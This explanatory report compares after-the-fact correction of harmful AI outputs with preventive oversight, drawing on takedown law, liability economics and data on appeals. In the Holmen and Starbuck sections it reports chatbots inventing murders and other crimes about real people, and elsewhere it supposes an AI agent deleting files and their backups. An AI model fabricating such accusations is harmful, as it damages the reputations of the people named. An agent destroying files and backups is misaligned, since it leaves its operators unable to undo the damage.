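# When correcting AI outputs after the fact can replace preventive oversight

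## What do reactive correction and preventive oversight each involve?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes produce outputs that harm people. For example, a chatbot may falsely say that a real person committed a crime, an image generator may turn an ordinary photograph into a nude, a scoring program may refuse a sound loan application, or a software agent may delete the wrong files. There are broadly two ways to deal with such harms. *Reactive correction* is any remedy that starts after the harmful output exists: removal, rectification, reversal, a change to the system, or compensation. *Preventive oversight* is any check that acts before an output reaches people or takes effect. Lawyers call these *ex post* and *ex ante* measures. Much of internet law already relies on correction, which raises the question of how far correction could replace prevention for AI. The answer may depend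 on the harm, because a lender can reopen a refused application, but a person who has read instructions for making a poison still knows them after they are taken down.

In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) classify licensing, testing before deployment and limits on capabilities as preventive, and incident reporting and content takedown as responsive. Lawsuits for damages have elements of both, because they compensate victims afterwards and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to take care beforehand.

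A simple case from Norway can illustrate both approaches. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who lives in Trondheim, asked OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT who he was. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT said he had been sentenced to 21 years in prison for murdering two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and had also tried to murder a third. None of this had happened, though noyb, the European digital rights group that took up his case, said the story included true details of his personal life.

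### The reactive route

Reactive correction can't start until someone notices the problem output. In this case the victim, Holmen, noticed because he happened to type in his own name. The output then has to be reported to someone with the power to act on it, which can be the service itself, a regulator or a court. Holmen and noyb went to the Norwegian data protection authority and argued that OpenAI had broken the accuracy principle in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. A report also has to identify the output well enough for a stranger to find and judge it. Whoever handles the complaint then decides whether it is right, which for an accusation of murder means checking facts outside the conversation. If the complaint succeeds, the service removes or corrects the output, or makes the system refuse such questions in future. Anyone disadvantaged by that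 change may object and ask for the material to be restored.

*Notice and takedown* is the version of this procedure in which a service receives the report and must decide, without a judge reviewing the material first, whether to remove it.

"Correcting" an output can mean deleting the answer from the chat record, removing copies that readers may have saved or forwarded, or changing the system that produced it. Doing one of these does not accomplish the others. Noyb wanted the regulator to order OpenAI both to delete the output and to fine-tune its model, Dawn reported. Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples to change how a model behaves. By then, ChatGPT had already stopped producing the murder story. Noyb attributed this to an update that let ChatGPT search the internet when someone asks about a person, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, but the group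 and Holmen still worried that the false information remained inside the model. The story's absence from current answers is therefore weak evidence that the model no longer stores it.

Some scholars want the law to require this deeper repair. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024) propose in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* that a firm whose AI breaks the law should have to know what the system's inputs were and how to retrain it to remedy the breach.

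Finally, the usual remedy for the victim's loss is money or a public retraction. When the output is a decision or an action, correcting it means reversing it, as when a lender reconsiders an application, a bank sends back a payment, or an administrator restores files from a backup.

### The preventive route

Holmen's question could have met a check at several points before the answer reached his screen.

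The earliest form of preventive oversight is testing before release. The developer's staff ask the unfinished model questions about little-known private people and count how often its answers are made up. If the rate is too high, they retrain the model or hold it back. They can't use this rate to predict which particular person will later get a false answer.

Developers can also train a model to refuse by rewarding it for declining certain requests or, in a case like this one, for replying that it has no reliable information about the person. The check is then part of the model, so no other program has to recognise a bad answer.

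An *output filter* is software that inspects a model's answer and can block it before delivery. A filter for Holmen's case might withhold any answer that links a full name to a serious crime unless a retrieved source supports the claim. The developer can adjust a filter without retraining the model.

The last check is human approval, where a person reads the proposed output and decides whether to release it. Chatbot companies do not do this for ordinary answers. It suits less frequent and more consequential outputs, such as a refusal of welfare benefits or a proposed transfer from a company's account by an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks as well as writing replies. For systems it classed as high-risk, the draft of the EU's AI Act that Kretschmer and colleagues analysed combined human oversight with assessment and registration before the product went on the market.

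All of these checks have to cover harmless outputs as well as harmful ones, because nobody knows in advance which are which. By contrast, a person who complains has already found the specific output at issue.

Staydown, a duty or technique that blocks copies of material already removed once, falls between reactive correction and preventive oversight. After a successful complaint, the service computes a digital fingerprint of the removed file and compares new uploads against it. The remedy is reactive for the first person to complain, who has already been harmed by the publication, but preventive for every later copy, because the service matches the file before anyone sees it. Fingerprinting needs something stable to match, so it works on a photograph that people upload repeatedly, but much less well on a sentence that is worded differently each time.

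### Three laws built on complaints

Kretschmer and colleagues write that, from the 1990s, lawmakers around the world decided to hold providers of digital services liable only after an actual breach of law, for example when a provider knew of illegal material and left it up. Lawmakers thought that treating a website as the publisher of everything its users wrote would hinder new products. Most of the evidence on how complaint systems perform comes from laws in this tradition, and three of them matter most here.

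The oldest is section 512 of US copyright law, which Congress added in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA). It set up a *safe harbour*, a rule that frees a service from liability if it acts properly on notices. A video site that qualifies owes no money damages for its users' infringements, and courts can issue only limited orders against it. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* calls this a "grand bargain" between the content industries and internet companies, in which copyright owners get quick removal and the services need not monitor what users post.

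The procedure has five steps, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* sets out:

1. The copyright owner sends a signed notice that identifies the work and the infringing material, gives enough information to locate it, and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised.
2. The service removes the material "expeditiously". The law gives no number of hours, and a large service has to be faster than a small one.
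3. The service promptly tells the user who uploaded it.
4. The user may send a counter-notice, under penalty of perjury, stating that the removal was a mistake.
5. The service puts the material back after ten to fourteen business days, unless the owner has gone to court in the meantime.

Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim in a notice or counter-notice can be liable for the other side's damages and legal fees. Compliance is voluntary, but a service that ignores notices loses its protection and may have to defend itself in court. A takedown applies only to the item identified in the notice. The Copyright Office says one reason a work may be visible again after a successful takedown is that it is a different instance of the same material.

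The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 applies the same idea to all kinds of illegal content. Under the Council of the EU's text, a hosting service is not liable for content a user stores there if it does not know the content is illegal, or if it acts quickly once it does. Any person or organisation may send a notice giving reasons and the item's exact electronic location. A notice counts as giving the service knowledge only if a diligent provider could see the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". This test is easier to apply to a stolen film than to a disputed accusation.

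The Act gives complainants and uploaders more rights than section 512 does. The service must tell the complainant what it decided and give the uploader a statement of reasons for any removal. All but the smallest platforms must let both challenge the decision free of charge for at least six months, and may not rely on automated tools alone to decide these challenges. Either party can then turn to a certified outside body, whose decision is not binding, or to a court. The Act forbids any general obligation to monitor what users store, but it leaves limited room for staydown, since courts and authorities may still order a service to "terminate or prevent" a particular infringement.

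Only the copyright owner can use Section 512 to have an intimate image removed, and the Copyright Office explains that a person who appears in a photograph but did not take it most likely does not own the copyright. U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) lets the person in the picture request removal. It covers intimate images published without that person's consent, including sexual deepfakes, meaning synthetic intimate or sexualised images of a real person made or shared without consent. (The statute's term is "digital forgery", and it applies only where a reasonable viewer could not tell the image from a real one.) The request must be in writing, with a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image and a brief statement that it is not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies".

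That last duty is the closest any of the three laws comes to staydown, though the Act's text does not require platforms to screen later uploads. The Act also differs from a DMCA safe harbour. Removal is compulsory, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has enforced the duty since May 2026. The liability shield protects a platform that removes an image in good faith, on facts that make unlawful publication apparent, even if the image turns out to be lawful. The Act has no counter-notice step.

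### When the publisher is a model

All three laws are written for cases in which a user posts something, a service stores it, and others can find it in a public place. A chatbot's answer may involve none of these.

Such answers are often private. The murder story about Holmen had no web address, so he could not have given the "exact electronic location" that a European notice requires. He could have given the date and the question, but the same question may produce a different answer the next day. Outsiders also have difficulty learning who else has read a falsehood. When Robert Starbuck, an American activist and filmmaker, sued Google for defamation over statements by its AI products, Google replied that he had not alleged who received any of them. His complaint put the audience at 2,843,917 users, a figure that came from Google's AI and that Google called unreliable.

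Models also generate each answer anew. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the judge, Adams (2026), let the case go forward and recounted the complaint's allegations without deciding whether they are true. According to the complaint, Starbuck first complained publicly in December 2023, heard from a Google employee the same day, and sent letters that reached the legal department in July and August 2025. The complaint then lists 22 outputs from between 14 August and 17 October 2025, which accuse him of crimes including sexual assaults, abusing an ex-wife who does not exist, taking part in the riot at the US Capitol and shooting a man in the leg. Deleting a stored web page removes the content at that address, but deleting the answer about the shooting would not stop the next one from accusing him of a different crime. To get the effect of a takedown, the company has to change the model or put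 a filter in front of it, and this correction is also preventive because it affects the answers later readers get.

Chatbot output also has no uploader. Under section 512 and the Digital Services Act, the uploader is the person who is told about a removal and has a reason to contest it. If a politician complains about an accurate account of his own conviction on a video site, whoever posted it can object. But if the complaint leads a chatbot to stop mentioning the conviction, nobody is notified, and later users won't know that anything was left out.

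It is also unclear whether the safe harbours cover AI outputs at all, because the European exemption for hosts covers information "provided by a recipient of the service". In May 2026 a regional court in Munich ruled on a case in which one of the AI summaries above Google's search results had wrongly linked a publishing house to subscription scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content and denied Google the exemptions for hosts and search engines (LG München I, 2026). Google planned to appeal, according to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*. The law firm SKW Schwarz found that another German court had approached the question differently. In the United States, the Take It Down Act applies mainly to platforms that "primarily" provide a forum for user-generated content, and the National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) lists AI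 tools that produce images rather than host them as an unsettled case.

The older arrangement applies again once someone posts a model's output on a public site. A fake nude on a social network has an uploader, a web address and a host, so a complaint can follow the usual steps. Removing the image, however, doesn't change the model that generated it.

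## What must hold for correction to be as good as prevention?

Economists studied this choice for ordinary accidents decades before it arose for AI. They usually compare liability, which makes people pay afterwards for harm they cause, with safety regulation, which requires precautions in advance. They mostly model how much the prospect of paying makes people more careful. A safe harbour weakens that incentive because a service that handles its notices properly owes no damages.

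### Four things that decide the choice

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) identifies four factors that determine which of the two works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the victim would sue, and what each system costs to run. He formalized most of the argument in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), which is also the source of the everyday examples below.

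The case for liability is stronger when private people understand a danger better than officials do. Someone about to fell a tree in his own garden knows more than any authority about whether it could hit the neighbour's garage, so it makes sense to let him decide and make him pay if he gets it wrong. With carcinogens or drug side effects, an authority that employs medical experts may know more. AI developers know things about their systems that officials don't, but they may still misjudge the danger. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) assumes that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm their systems will do. If so, the threat of having to pay deters them less, because they don't expect to cause the harm.

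The ability to pay matters because nobody can lose more than they have. A firm with $60,000 that might cause $100,000 of damage will take only as much care as if the damage were $60,000. Economists call such an injurer *judgment-proof*. Large firms can be judgment-proof too, and Shavell gives collapsing dams and nuclear accidents as examples. Insurance partly solves this problem because it gives the insurer a reason to check the firm's precautions, but it also gives the firm less reason to be careful. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) finds that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's checks outweigh this loss of caution. He thinks this would happen for developers of the most advanced AI only if governments required them to insure against catastrophic risks.

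Insurers seem undecided about AI. Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have tried to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies, while *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes insurers piloting cover for losses from chatbot errors.

Shavell notes that victims may also fail to sue when a harm is hard to trace to its source, appears only after many years, or is spread over so many people that none of them finds a lawsuit worthwhile. A patient with lung cancer may not know whether to blame his workplace, medical X-rays or neither. Harm from AI outputs can also be hard to trace. If an employer had read the murder story about Holmen before Holmen did and dropped his application without saying why, Holmen would have had no reason to suspect a chatbot.

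Liability usually costs less to run than preventive oversight, because courts and complaint desks act only after something goes wrong, whereas an output filter has to inspect every answer. The advantage shrinks when harm is widespread. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, give the example of air pollution, where good rules cost less than letting every injured person take the polluters to court.

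### Why Shavell usually wants both

Shavell's model covers knowledge, ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit, but not running costs. A firm spends an amount *x* on care. This lowers the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, with each extra dollar helping less than the one before. An accident causes harm *h*, which differs from firm to firm. The socially best level of care for each firm minimises *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. At that level, one more dollar of care would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm.

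Under liability, a firm with assets *y* whose victims sue with probability *q* minimises *x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*. If victims always sue and the firm can always pay, this is identical to society's sum and the firm takes the right amount of care. Otherwise it takes too little. Because each firm knows its own *h*, more dangerous firms still spend more on care, at least until the harm they could do exceeds their assets.

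A regulator can't observe *h* for each firm, so it has to set one standard for all of them. The best single standard is the amount of care that suits a firm of average dangerousness. This makes safer firms spend too much on care and lets more dangerous firms spend too little.

When society uses both a regulatory standard and liability, every firm must meet the standard and pay for any harm it does. Each firm therefore spends the required minimum or the amount it would spend under liability alone, whichever is greater. Since liability pushes the more dangerous firms above the minimum, the regulator can lower the standard and spare safer firms some needless expense.

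Shavell works through an example in which the harm from an accident is equally likely to be any whole number of thousands of dollars between $10,000 and $100,000. The best standard for regulation alone is $86.12 of care per firm. How much liability adds depends on how far firms can escape it:

| Firm's assets and chance of a lawsuit | Better of the two if used alone | Best standard when used together | Firms that the standard affects |
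|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | Liability | $70 | Those that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 and 65% | Liability | $76 | Those that would cause less than about $31,000 |
| $60,000 and 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All |

At $60,000 and 50%, the threat of liability is so weak that no firm does more than the standard requires, so adding liability to regulation changes nothing. If victims always sue and firms can always pay, regulation adds nothing to liability. Using both is best in the wide range between these extremes, which is why Shavell calls joint use generally advantageous. For AI, a right to sue therefore adds little to weak rules if few victims learn what happened to them.

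In an extension of the model, part of the danger is common to all firms, and only the regulator knows how large it is. Firms guess that it adds $10,000 to the harm. If it adds $20,000, the best joint standard rises from $70 to $81. If it adds nothing, the best standard is zero, because firms are already more careful than they need to be. So the case for regulation is stronger when firms underestimate the risk, provided that the regulator knows its true size.

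### Unclear duties and unequal wealth

In Shavell's model, firms know exactly what they will owe if someone sues. Kolstad and colleagues drop that assumption and look at negligence, a form of liability in which the firm pays only if a court decides that it took too little care. The firm has to choose its precautions before it knows how much care the court will require.

When a firm is unsure what standard of care a court will apply, an extra dollar spent on care reduces both the chance of an accident and the chance that the court will find the firm negligent. If the firm knows roughly what the standard will be, a little extra care greatly improves its chances in court, and it may spend more than is socially useful. If it has very little idea, extra care hardly changes its chances, and it spends too little. Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example of a technology with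 great legal uncertainty. AI seems to be in that position now, as German courts disagree even on whether Google is responsible for its AI summaries as its own content.

A minimum safety standard helps here because the firm knows that no court will accept less. The standard makes every firm more careful, which is an improvement if firms were doing too little but harmful if they were already doing too much. Kolstad and colleagues also found that when firms can also be sued, the regulator should generally set the standard below the ideal level of care, since the remaining threat of a lawsuit brings firms the rest of the way. They suggest regulation alone where victims have no prospect of winning a lawsuit, as might happen with a new harm whose effects are unclear but possibly catastrophic, or with losses so small that each victim hardly notices them.

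The version that Kolstad and colleagues published in 1990 had a gap in its proof. It treated the damages a firm expects to pay *if a court finds it negligent* as equal to the damages it would expect from accidents in general. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, pointed out that the two can differ. They also showed that the argument works under mild extra assumptions, for instance that courts base damages on the average harm for that kind of accident instead of the actual harm.

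Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, made a more serious objection. In Shavell's model, using liability and regulation together helps only because courts keep making the same mistake. If only half of injurers ever face a lawsuit, a court could restore the incentive to take care by doubling the damages in the cases it does see. Schmitz proved that if courts make this adjustment and injurers are equally wealthy, joint use is never better than using whichever of the two works best alone. He also showed that joint use can be worthwhile if injurers differ in wealth. The regulatory standard controls those too poor to pay damages, and liability gives richer ones a reason to go beyond the standard.

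Both parts of his argument support joint use for AI. To double the damages, a court has to know that half the cases are missing, and nobody has a reliable count of the AI harms that victims never discover. AI suppliers also range from some of the world's richest companies to individuals who put an image generator online.

### A comparison for a single output

These models explain how much care a firm will take. They don't tell a company or a regulator whether to rely on complaints or on a filter for a given kind of output. The comparison that follows is this report's own and uses invented values. It counts two costs, the harm that gets through and the good outputs that people lose by mistake, and averages them over all outputs:

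- **Correction:** pH(1 − caχ) + (1 − p)wV
- **Prevention:** pHm + (1 − p)fV

Let *p* be the chance that an output is harmful, *H* the size of the harm and *V* the value of a good output. For correction, coverage, *c*, is the share of harmful outputs that someone reports, and *a* is the share of valid reports that the service acts on. Harm reduction, *χ*, is the share of the harm that removal still avoids, which depends on how quickly the harm builds up. The share of good outputs that the service wrongly removes is *w*. For prevention, *m* is the share of harmful outputs that the filter misses, and *f* is the share of good outputs that it wrongly blocks. The comparison excludes operating costs.

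Suppose one output in a thousand is harmful (p = 0.001) and a good output is worth 1. People report 80% of the harmful outputs, the service acts on 90% of the valid reports, and removal avoids 90% of the harm in those cases. Correction then avoids 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65%, of the harm, and wrongly removes 0.1% of good outputs. The filter prevents more harm, missing only 10% of harmful outputs, but it wrongly blocks 2% of good ones.

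If a harmful output does ten times as much harm as a good one does good (H = 10), correction costs 0.0035 in remaining harm and 0.0010 in wrongful removals, about 0.0045 altogether. Prevention costs only 0.001 in harm but 0.020 in wrongful blocking, about 0.021 altogether. At H = 1,000 the harm dominates and prevention wins:

| | No control | Correction | Prevention | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
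| H = 10 | 0.010 | 0.0045 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| H = 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.056 |

At H = 10, the filter is worse than doing nothing, because it blocks about 20 good outputs for every harmful output produced. The filter and correction do equally well at an H of about 75. If people report only one harmful output in ten, that figure falls to about 23.

In the last column, complaints catch some of what the filter misses. The remaining harm is pHm(1 − caχ), which at H = 1,000 is 1 × 0.1 × 0.352, or about 0.035. The filter and mistaken complaints also block some good outputs, which adds a loss of 0.021. The total of 0.056 is less than half the loss under prevention alone. With these values, adding the filter to a complaint system reduces the total loss once H exceeds about 63, and a filter without complaints never gives the lowest loss.

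The figure of 0.056 assumes that people are as likely to report a harmful output that got past the filter as any other harmful output, and that the later steps work equally well for it. This may be too optimistic, because the outputs that a filter misses are probably the less obvious ones, and people may miss them too. If people report only 40% of them, the total rises to 0.089, which is still better than the filter alone.

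In these formulas, when the harm H is large enough, mistakes with good outputs hardly affect the total, and correction matches prevention only if caχ is at least 1 − m. Against a filter that misses 10% of harmful outputs, the product has to reach 0.9. If reporting, action and harm reduction are all equally good, each has to be about 97%. A weakness in any one of them is enough to keep the product too low, since even a perfect response to reports can't help with outputs that nobody reports. The required product is much lower if the filter is poor. With the values above, correction would match a filter that missed 35% of harmful outputs.

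### Where the sum breaks down

When harm is irreversible, removing the output doesn't help the person already harmed, so χ is zero for that output. The formulas still apply, and prevention is then better once H exceeds about 21. But they need a value for H in the same units as V, which is hard to set for a death. Compensation afterwards doesn't solve this. D'Antoni and Tabbach (2019), in *The Complementary Role of Liability and Safety Regulation*, studied accidents in which compensation can only be partial, as with death or serious injury, and in which victims can affect their own exposure to the risk. They found that negligence liability alone gives inefficient results and that the best policy may combine it with regulation.

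Very large harms create a different difficulty because p, which the sum treats as fixed, depends on how careful the developer is. Shavell's model shows that developers become less careful when they can't lose any more. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a hypothetical AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance, so the company would have no financial reason to prevent an even higher toll. Relying on correction could therefore make the harms that are hardest to correct more likely. Governments might compensate victims in the company's place, but Tran argues that some cross-border AI harms would exceed what any single state could remedy.

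The sum also assumes that someone can still complain and someone else can still act. An AI agent that deletes a company's files may also delete the backups. A person who follows false medical advice may die before reporting it, and a bankrupt developer may have no staff left to retrain its model. In such cases c, a or χ falls towards zero when H is largest, so using their averages gives a badly wrong answer.

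For example, suppose 999 of every 1,000 harmful outputs cause 10 units of harm each, while the other causes a million and also disables whoever would have corrected it. The average harm is about 1,010, so the formula gives a correction cost of 0.36. The true cost is about 1.0, because nearly all the harm comes from the one output that nobody can correct. Someone watching this complaint system would see it handle most of the small cases successfully for a long time, and might conclude that it was working.

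### The case for waiting

So far the regulator has known roughly what to prevent, but with a new technology it may not. Trout describes AI as a classic case of the *Collingridge dilemma*, named after David Collingridge, who wrote about the social control of technology in 1980. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody can foresee its effects, and hard to change by the time they are clear. Tran argues that even sophisticated checks in advance can't reliably anticipate harms that emerge only when people use a system, and that researchers have neglected what should happen after harm occurs.

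Acting early on poor information can block many good outputs. In the comparison above, the filter wrongly blocked 2% of them. If people who understand the technology badly write an early rule that wrongly blocks 20%, prevention beats correction only when H exceeds about 790, instead of 75. People who would have benefited from the blocked outputs may never learn what they missed, so they are unlikely to complain.

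Correcting problems afterward is most attractive if using the technology reveals its risks. Guerreiro and colleagues discuss a 2024 model by Gans in which people learn about AI's social costs by adopting it. If they can reverse the adoption, this learning can justify spreading the technology *faster*. They contrast it with a model by Acemoglu and Lensman in which people learn about the risk of disaster simply as time passes. In that model, delaying adoption can be better. Guerreiro and colleagues also quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who says companies have to "ship product and learn".

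Lawsuits, like advance rules, can discourage useful products. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) model courts that sometimes hold safe firms liable by mistake. Some safe firms therefore stay out of the market, even when their products would benefit society. A regulator can encourage them to enter by examining firms beforehand and reducing or removing the later liability of those it declares safe. The regulator makes mistakes too, so complete protection from liability makes sense only if the activity is valuable enough or unsafe firms rarely pass the examination. The argument also holds only if firms receive less than the full social benefit of what they make and no subsidy makes up the difference.

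Guerreiro and colleagues propose a middle course in which a regulator first decides whether a developer may release its system to everyone or must try it on a limited number of users. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to approve or withdraw the system. In their model, the harm to others grows with the number of users, so a small trial produces information while limiting the damage. This policy achieves the best possible outcome even if the regulator doesn't know how dangerous the developer believes the system to be. A tax on the harm generally does not, because an optimistic developer expects to pay little of it. An earlier version of their paper (2023) favoured combining compulsory testing with liability. This came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap, even for developers who couldn't pay full damages, but neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was enough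 on its own.

In their 2026 proposal, Guerreiro and colleagues assume that early harm in a trial is an imprecise but unbiased guide to long-run harm. But a trial lasting a few months would miss a risk that took years to appear, and a small trial could miss a very rare disaster. A company must also be able to withdraw its AI system. It can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

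## How many harmful outputs are ever reported?

When a bank's scoring program wrongly refuses a man a loan, the bank will hear from him only if he learns that the refusal was a mistake, not just that he was refused. He also has to trace the mistake to the program rather than to a clerk or his own credit history. Then he has to find someone who accepts complaints and think that complaining is worth the trouble.

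Coverage is the product of the four pass rates, where each rate counts only the people who got through the earlier steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program wrongly refuses 1,000 people. Of these, 60% realise that something is wrong (600), half of those suspect the program (300), 70% of those find the complaints desk (210), and 40% of those complain (84). Coverage is 8.4%, although no step lost more than 60% of the people who reached it. If the bank made its form so easy that everyone who found the desk complained, coverage would still be only 21%.

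Even high pass rates multiply to a disappointing result:

| Pass rate at each of the four steps | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 95% | 81% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 50% | 6% |

About 95% of people must therefore pass each step to reach the 80% coverage in the earlier comparison of correction and prevention. Matching the filter in that comparison requires 97% coverage, so more than 99% must pass each step.

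Some victims rarely find out about the harmful output, such as a woman whose deepfake circulates in a private group. Users harmed in a private chat may not recognise the harm, and nobody else sees it. Coverage, the share of harmful outputs that are reported, also doesn't measure when reports arrive, though most of the delay in correcting an output comes before the report. Automated decisions about people should be an easier case, because the person usually receives a letter naming whoever made the decision.

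### Denied insurance claims

American health insurers publish some of the best figures on how often people challenge decisions. Insurers increasingly use AI to review requests, but the figures combine decisions made with and without AI, so they are evidence about appeals in general.

The lowest appeal rate is for plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal site where people buy their own insurance. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy research organisation KFF, analyses data that insurers must give the government about bills submitted after treatment. Insurers denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their own networks. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, or about 0.3%, and insurers upheld 66% of those appealed.

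A second set of figures covers *prior authorization*, where the insurer must approve treatment before the patient gets it. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports figures for Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance for older Americans, and for traditional Medicare, which the government runs.

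| Type of decision | Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov, claims after treatment, 2024 | 85 million | 0.3% | 34% |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, 2024 | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 81% |
| Traditional Medicare, prior authorization, 2022 | 72,000 | 6.4% | 29% |

(Success includes partial success for Medicare Advantage.)

The share of denials that are appealed doesn't show what share of wrongful denials are appealed, because many denials are correct. On HealthCare.gov, a quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as a duplicate or late claim, and only 5% were that the treatment wasn't medically necessary. A patient whose doctor sent the same bill twice has nothing to appeal. KFF also notes that if a doctor files a new claim instead of resubmitting the old one, the old one still counts as denied even if the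 insurer pays the new one.

The Medicare Advantage figures allow a rough estimate of the share of wrong denials that are appealed, if a successful appeal means that the denial was wrong. Patients and doctors appealed about 470,000 denials, won about 380,000 of those appeals, and left about 3.6 million other denials unchallenged. If one in ten of the unchallenged denials was also wrong, about half of all wrong denials were appealed. If one in five was wrong, about a third were. The share could reach 80% only if fewer than 3% of the unchallenged denials were wrong, compared with 81% of the appealed ones, which would require patients and doctors to be extremely good at telling which denials to challenge.

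Surveys suggest that many people don't make that judgment at all. In 2023, KFF found that only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, while 51% were unsure and 9% thought they didn't. Only one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance in the past year had filed a formal appeal.

The figures for 2025 are less useful here because a new federal rule required insurers to publish the share of prior authorization appeals that succeeded, but not the number of appeals. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that 14 of the largest insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately managed Medicaid (the public insurance for people on low incomes) and 43% on HealthCare.gov. The 67% isn't directly comparable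 with the 81% for 2024, because it covers only non-urgent requests to these insurers.

The difference in appeal success rates between the markets may have little to do with how many denials were wrong. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two markets. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers review their own denials more carefully. If so, low success rates in the other markets could partly reflect less careful review by insurers.

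### Michigan's fraud computer

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had committed fraud. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let it decide fraud cases without a human checking them. It flagged 53,633 cases, and when the state later reviewed some of them, it found that the system had been wrong in 93% of those it reviewed, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

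Michigan charged the people it accused a penalty of four times the money they supposedly owed, the highest in the country, and collected it by taking their wages and tax refunds, Government Technology reported. Many faced bills of tens of thousands of dollars.

The accused could appeal, and those who did nearly always won. A state audit in February 2016 found that officials had affirmed the fraud finding in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). A second audit that April found that the agency had not given people proper notice of the accusations in 2014, so they couldn't appeal in time. The agency also needed to explain better why it was accusing them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Without a clear explanation,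 people would have found it harder to show that they had done nothing wrong.

Government Technology found from agency records that officials should have known about the system's data problem more than a year before they stopped using the system unsupervised. Repayment took even longer, and by May 2017 the state had refunded $722,093, according to State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The state owed refunds in only 13% of the reversed cases, often because it had never collected the penalty in the others. It later said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. A person falsely accused in late 2013 who missed the deadline to appeal could therefore have waited over three years for a refund.

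### Why winning most appeals is a bad sign

A perfect appeals system could also produce few appeals and a high success rate, if errors were rare and everyone affected by one, and no one else, appealed. People with strong cases are also more likely to appeal, so the success rate probably exaggerates how often the original decisions were wrong. KFF cautions that some successful appeals merely supply a document that was missing from the first request.

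Appeals data from Medicare Advantage suggest that many winnable cases go unappealed. The share of denials appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, yet the success rate stayed above 80% in every year. If nearly everyone with a good case had already been appealing, the extra appeals should have been weaker and the success rate should have fallen. However, the mix of patients and treatments may also have changed over those years.

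Michigan provides a more direct check because the state reviewed the computer's findings. Appeals succeeded 92% of the time, and the error rate in the reviewed cases was 93%. The two groups of cases may overlap, but there is no sign that the people who appealed had unusually strong cases. People who didn't appeal seem to have been just as likely to be innocent.

When most appeals succeed but few people appeal, whoever runs the system should also re-examine the decisions nobody challenged. Michigan could have done this after the first few months of appeals.

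### What medicine knows about under-reporting

Medicine has faced the same problem for decades. Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to a national authority, usually voluntarily. Researchers have measured how often they do by searching medical records or monitoring patients intensively to count the side effects that occurred, then checking how many of those reached the authority.

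*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) brought together 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and in the middle half of the studies the figure ranged from 82% to 98%. The median was still 85% in 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% of 674 episodes over six years reached the national monitoring programme. Reporting was much better at one Australian centre, where 72% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report.

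These numbers are old, and reports have increased since. According to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, much of the growth in the European database seems to come from patients reporting non-serious reactions, and the extent of under-reporting remains unknown. A review of 21 studies found that patients often don't know a reporting system exists or are confused about how it works, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Patients lack knowledge on how to report adverse drug reactions*.

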